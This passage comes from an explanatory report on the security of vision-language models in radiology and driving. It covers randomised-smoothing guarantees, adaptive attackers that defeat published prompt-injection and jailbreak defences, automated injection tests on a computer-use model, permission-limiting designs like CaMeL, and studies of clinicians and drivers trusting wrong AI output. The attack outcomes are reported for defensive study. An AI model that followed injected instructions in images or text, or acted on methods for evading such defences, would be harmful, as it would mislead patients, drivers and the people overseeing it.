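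R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

The proof considers the model whose winning answer would lose votes fastest as the image changes. With two possible answers, the winner's share after a change of size d is at least Φ(z(pA) − d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, a change of 0.16 could lower the winner's share from 90% to 74%, and one of 0.32 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

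The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With a radius of 0.32, the guarantee therefore covers a change of about 2.6 brightness levels to each of 1,000 values. A sign that changes 1,000 values by 0.5 each has a size of √(1,000 × 0.25), or 15.8, about 49 times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee doesn't even cover the earlier linear example, in which each of 150,528 values changed by one brightness level, because that change has a size of 1.52. Guaranteeing a radius of 1.52 with the same votes would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.19, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

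Stronger noise also hides the content of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67% of images and correct with a guarantee on 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

*PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, adapts the method to medical models that choose among written labels, like those in the backdoor tests. Such models do badly on noisy images, and retraining them takes a lot of data. PromptSmooth therefore uses prompt learning, which trains only the prompt vectors, with 16 labelled images per class. It can also adjust these vectors again for each new image, without knowing its label.

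The table shows the share of bowel-tissue images, from nine classes, that the model PLIP classified correctly with a guarantee. The comparison method, Diffusion Smoothing, uses an image generator to remove the noise before the model classifies the image.

| Radius | Diffusion Smoothing | PromptSmooth, fixed vectors | PromptSmooth, vectors adjusted for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
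| 0.5 | 41.0% | 52.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 26.4% | 48.4% |
| 1.5 | 16.0% | 17.6% | 45.6% |

The results in the last column may be overstated, because Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes that the model stays the same when the attacker changes the image. If the system adjusts its vectors to each image, an altered image produces different vectors and therefore a slightly different model, which the proof doesn't cover. The fixed vectors avoid this problem, but at a radius of 1 they were hardly better than the older method.

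Results on chest X-rays were poor with either version. At a radius of 0.5, the full method gave correct, guaranteed answers for 52.8% of images in a two-class test and 33.4% in a three-class test, about what guessing would achieve. PromptSmooth is fast, however. After 40 seconds of training, it certified an image in 1.9 seconds, while Diffusion Smoothing took 4 minutes 40 seconds.

A VLM that writes sentences poses another problem, because it rarely gives identically worded answers to two noisy copies of an image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, used a second language model to sort the answers into groups before counting votes. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6 with images designed to make it answer harmful requests, so the only groups were harmful and harmless.

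With 100 noisy copies, the guaranteed radius was about half the radius with 10,000. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors, and processing 1,000 took 38 seconds. A radiologist could wait that long for a draft, but a car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in 2.8 seconds. Seferis and colleagues explain how the method could certify a robot's choice among fixed commands, but they didn't test it on a robot.

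An answer can be guaranteed not to change and still be wrong. For one request, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy images, so there was no safe answer to certify. The method also depends on the second model's judgement, and the proof allows for mistakes only if they are equally likely in both directions. If half of the answers are harmful and the second model passes a fifth of those as harmless, the harmless group appears to have 60% of the votes, and the system reports a guarantee that doesn't hold.

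### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. Against NutVLM, for example, the attacker would look for a patch that misleads the driving model and keeps the detector's measurements in the normal range. An attack that predates the defence is a much easier test to pass. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger attackers had broken many defences that had seemed to work.

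The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) designed new attacks against 12 published defences against prompt injection and the bypassing of safety rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including some that train a model to separate instructions from data.

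| Defence | Did the test use an attacker who knew the defence? |
|---|---|
| NutVLM | No: the attacks targeted the driving model, not the detector |
| SafeMed-R1 | Partly: the attack used the hardened model's own gradients, but was the kind it had trained on |
| Randomised smoothing with a fixed model | Not needed within the radius, where the proof covers every attacker |
| PromptSmooth, adjusted for each image | No, and the proof may not apply |

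Of these results, only the guarantee for a fixed model clearly holds against an informed attacker, and it covers only image changes far smaller than a sign. SafeMed-R1's result of 82% to 84% is better evidence than a test using images made to attack another model would be, but a different method of searching for harmful changes might lower it considerably.

Some developers now run adaptive tests themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, covers injections that the model encounters while operating a computer through screenshots. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that revises its attack after each failure. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. The extra safeguards lowered the success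 rate over 200 attempts to 57.1%.

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Attacks on some tasks therefore seem to fail however often they are repeated, while attacks on others succeed quickly. The tests are relevant to images because the model receives the screen as a picture, but they involve computer tasks rather than scans or roads. Anthropic also tested its own product, although an outside company built the attacker.

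### Limits outside the model

An informed attacker can probably mislead the model eventually, but a designer can limit the consequences. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tested narrow permissions with a system called CaMeL. One language model turns the user's request into a small program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break fixed rules, such as sending a private file to an unknown address.

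CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of office-type assistants, compared with 84% for the same assistant without protection. This is a modest drop in exchange for security that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. However, the test used text, and the design doesn't protect the content of an answer. If false text in a scan causes the second model to conclude that a liver is healthy, the system's permissions don't prevent it from writing that in the report.

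A digital signature could protect the scan itself. The scanner computes a code from the image file with a secret key, and the reporting software checks the code before it passes the image to the model. Any later change to the signed data makes the check fail. The DICOM standard already supports signatures. However, a hospital system that resizes or recompresses a scan for legitimate reasons also breaks the signature, so it would need its own key to sign the new version. A signature also can't detect an attack placed in front of the camera, so a correctly signed road image would still contain the attacker's poster.

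Some cars also have extra sensors and an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the language model. IIHS linked automatic braking for pedestrians to a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. This backup would make some successful attacks harmless but miss many others. If the brake uses the same camera as the model, one poster might mislead both.

| Safeguard | Evidence | What it leaves open |
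|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Tested against injections in text | False diagnoses and descriptions |
| Signed image files | Recommended; no attack test on a medical VLM among these studies | Changes before signing, and objects in the scene |
| Comparison with other sensors | Tested on cars without a language model, where some combined attacks got through | Cars that have only cameras |
| Fixed braking rules | Tested in ordinary traffic, not against attacks on a VLM | Darkness, and wrong turns without an obstacle |

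Fixed rules are most useful where a safe limit is easy to state. Software can stop a drone from landing if it detects people below, or block a drug dose above a set maximum. It is much harder to write a rule that detects a missing tumour.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

The radiologist is the last safeguard against a missed tumour. Clusmann and colleagues had little success using a second copy of a model to catch hidden instructions, which makes human review more important. Most research on human review concerns ordinary AI errors, not attacks, but it shows how often people follow wrong advice.

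In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. With each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
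|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If radiologists overlooked 55% of manipulated drafts instead of the 10% assumed in the earlier example, attacks would harm one patient about every 20 months instead of every nine years. The comparison is rough, because a wrong rating on this scale doesn't always harm the patient, and radiologists may take more care with real patients than in a study.

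Explanations from the AI don't seem to protect clinicians from its biased advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Many of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have made the clinicians suspicious.

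An attack could be harder to catch than these errors. A model's accidental mistakes are sometimes absurd, but an attacker can choose a finding that is easy to miss and a report that sounds normal. Attacks would also be much rarer than the wrong suggestions in the mammography study, where nearly a quarter of the ratings were wrong. A radiologist who has signed thousands of good drafts has less reason to doubt the next one. Recording an opinion before opening the draft would keep the model from influencing that opinion, but would lose much of the time that drafting is meant to save.

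Drivers who supervise an assistance system have the same problem and only seconds to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people drive on a test track with an assistance system that worked almost perfectly until it failed to avoid an object in the car's path. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently expecting the car to deal with it.

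A warning can help the driver. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take control. In the simulated crossing attack, an average driver warned when the patch became visible would take over with about 7.5 metres left, just enough to stop on a dry road. But a model that no longer reports the pedestrian would not be expected to give that warning.
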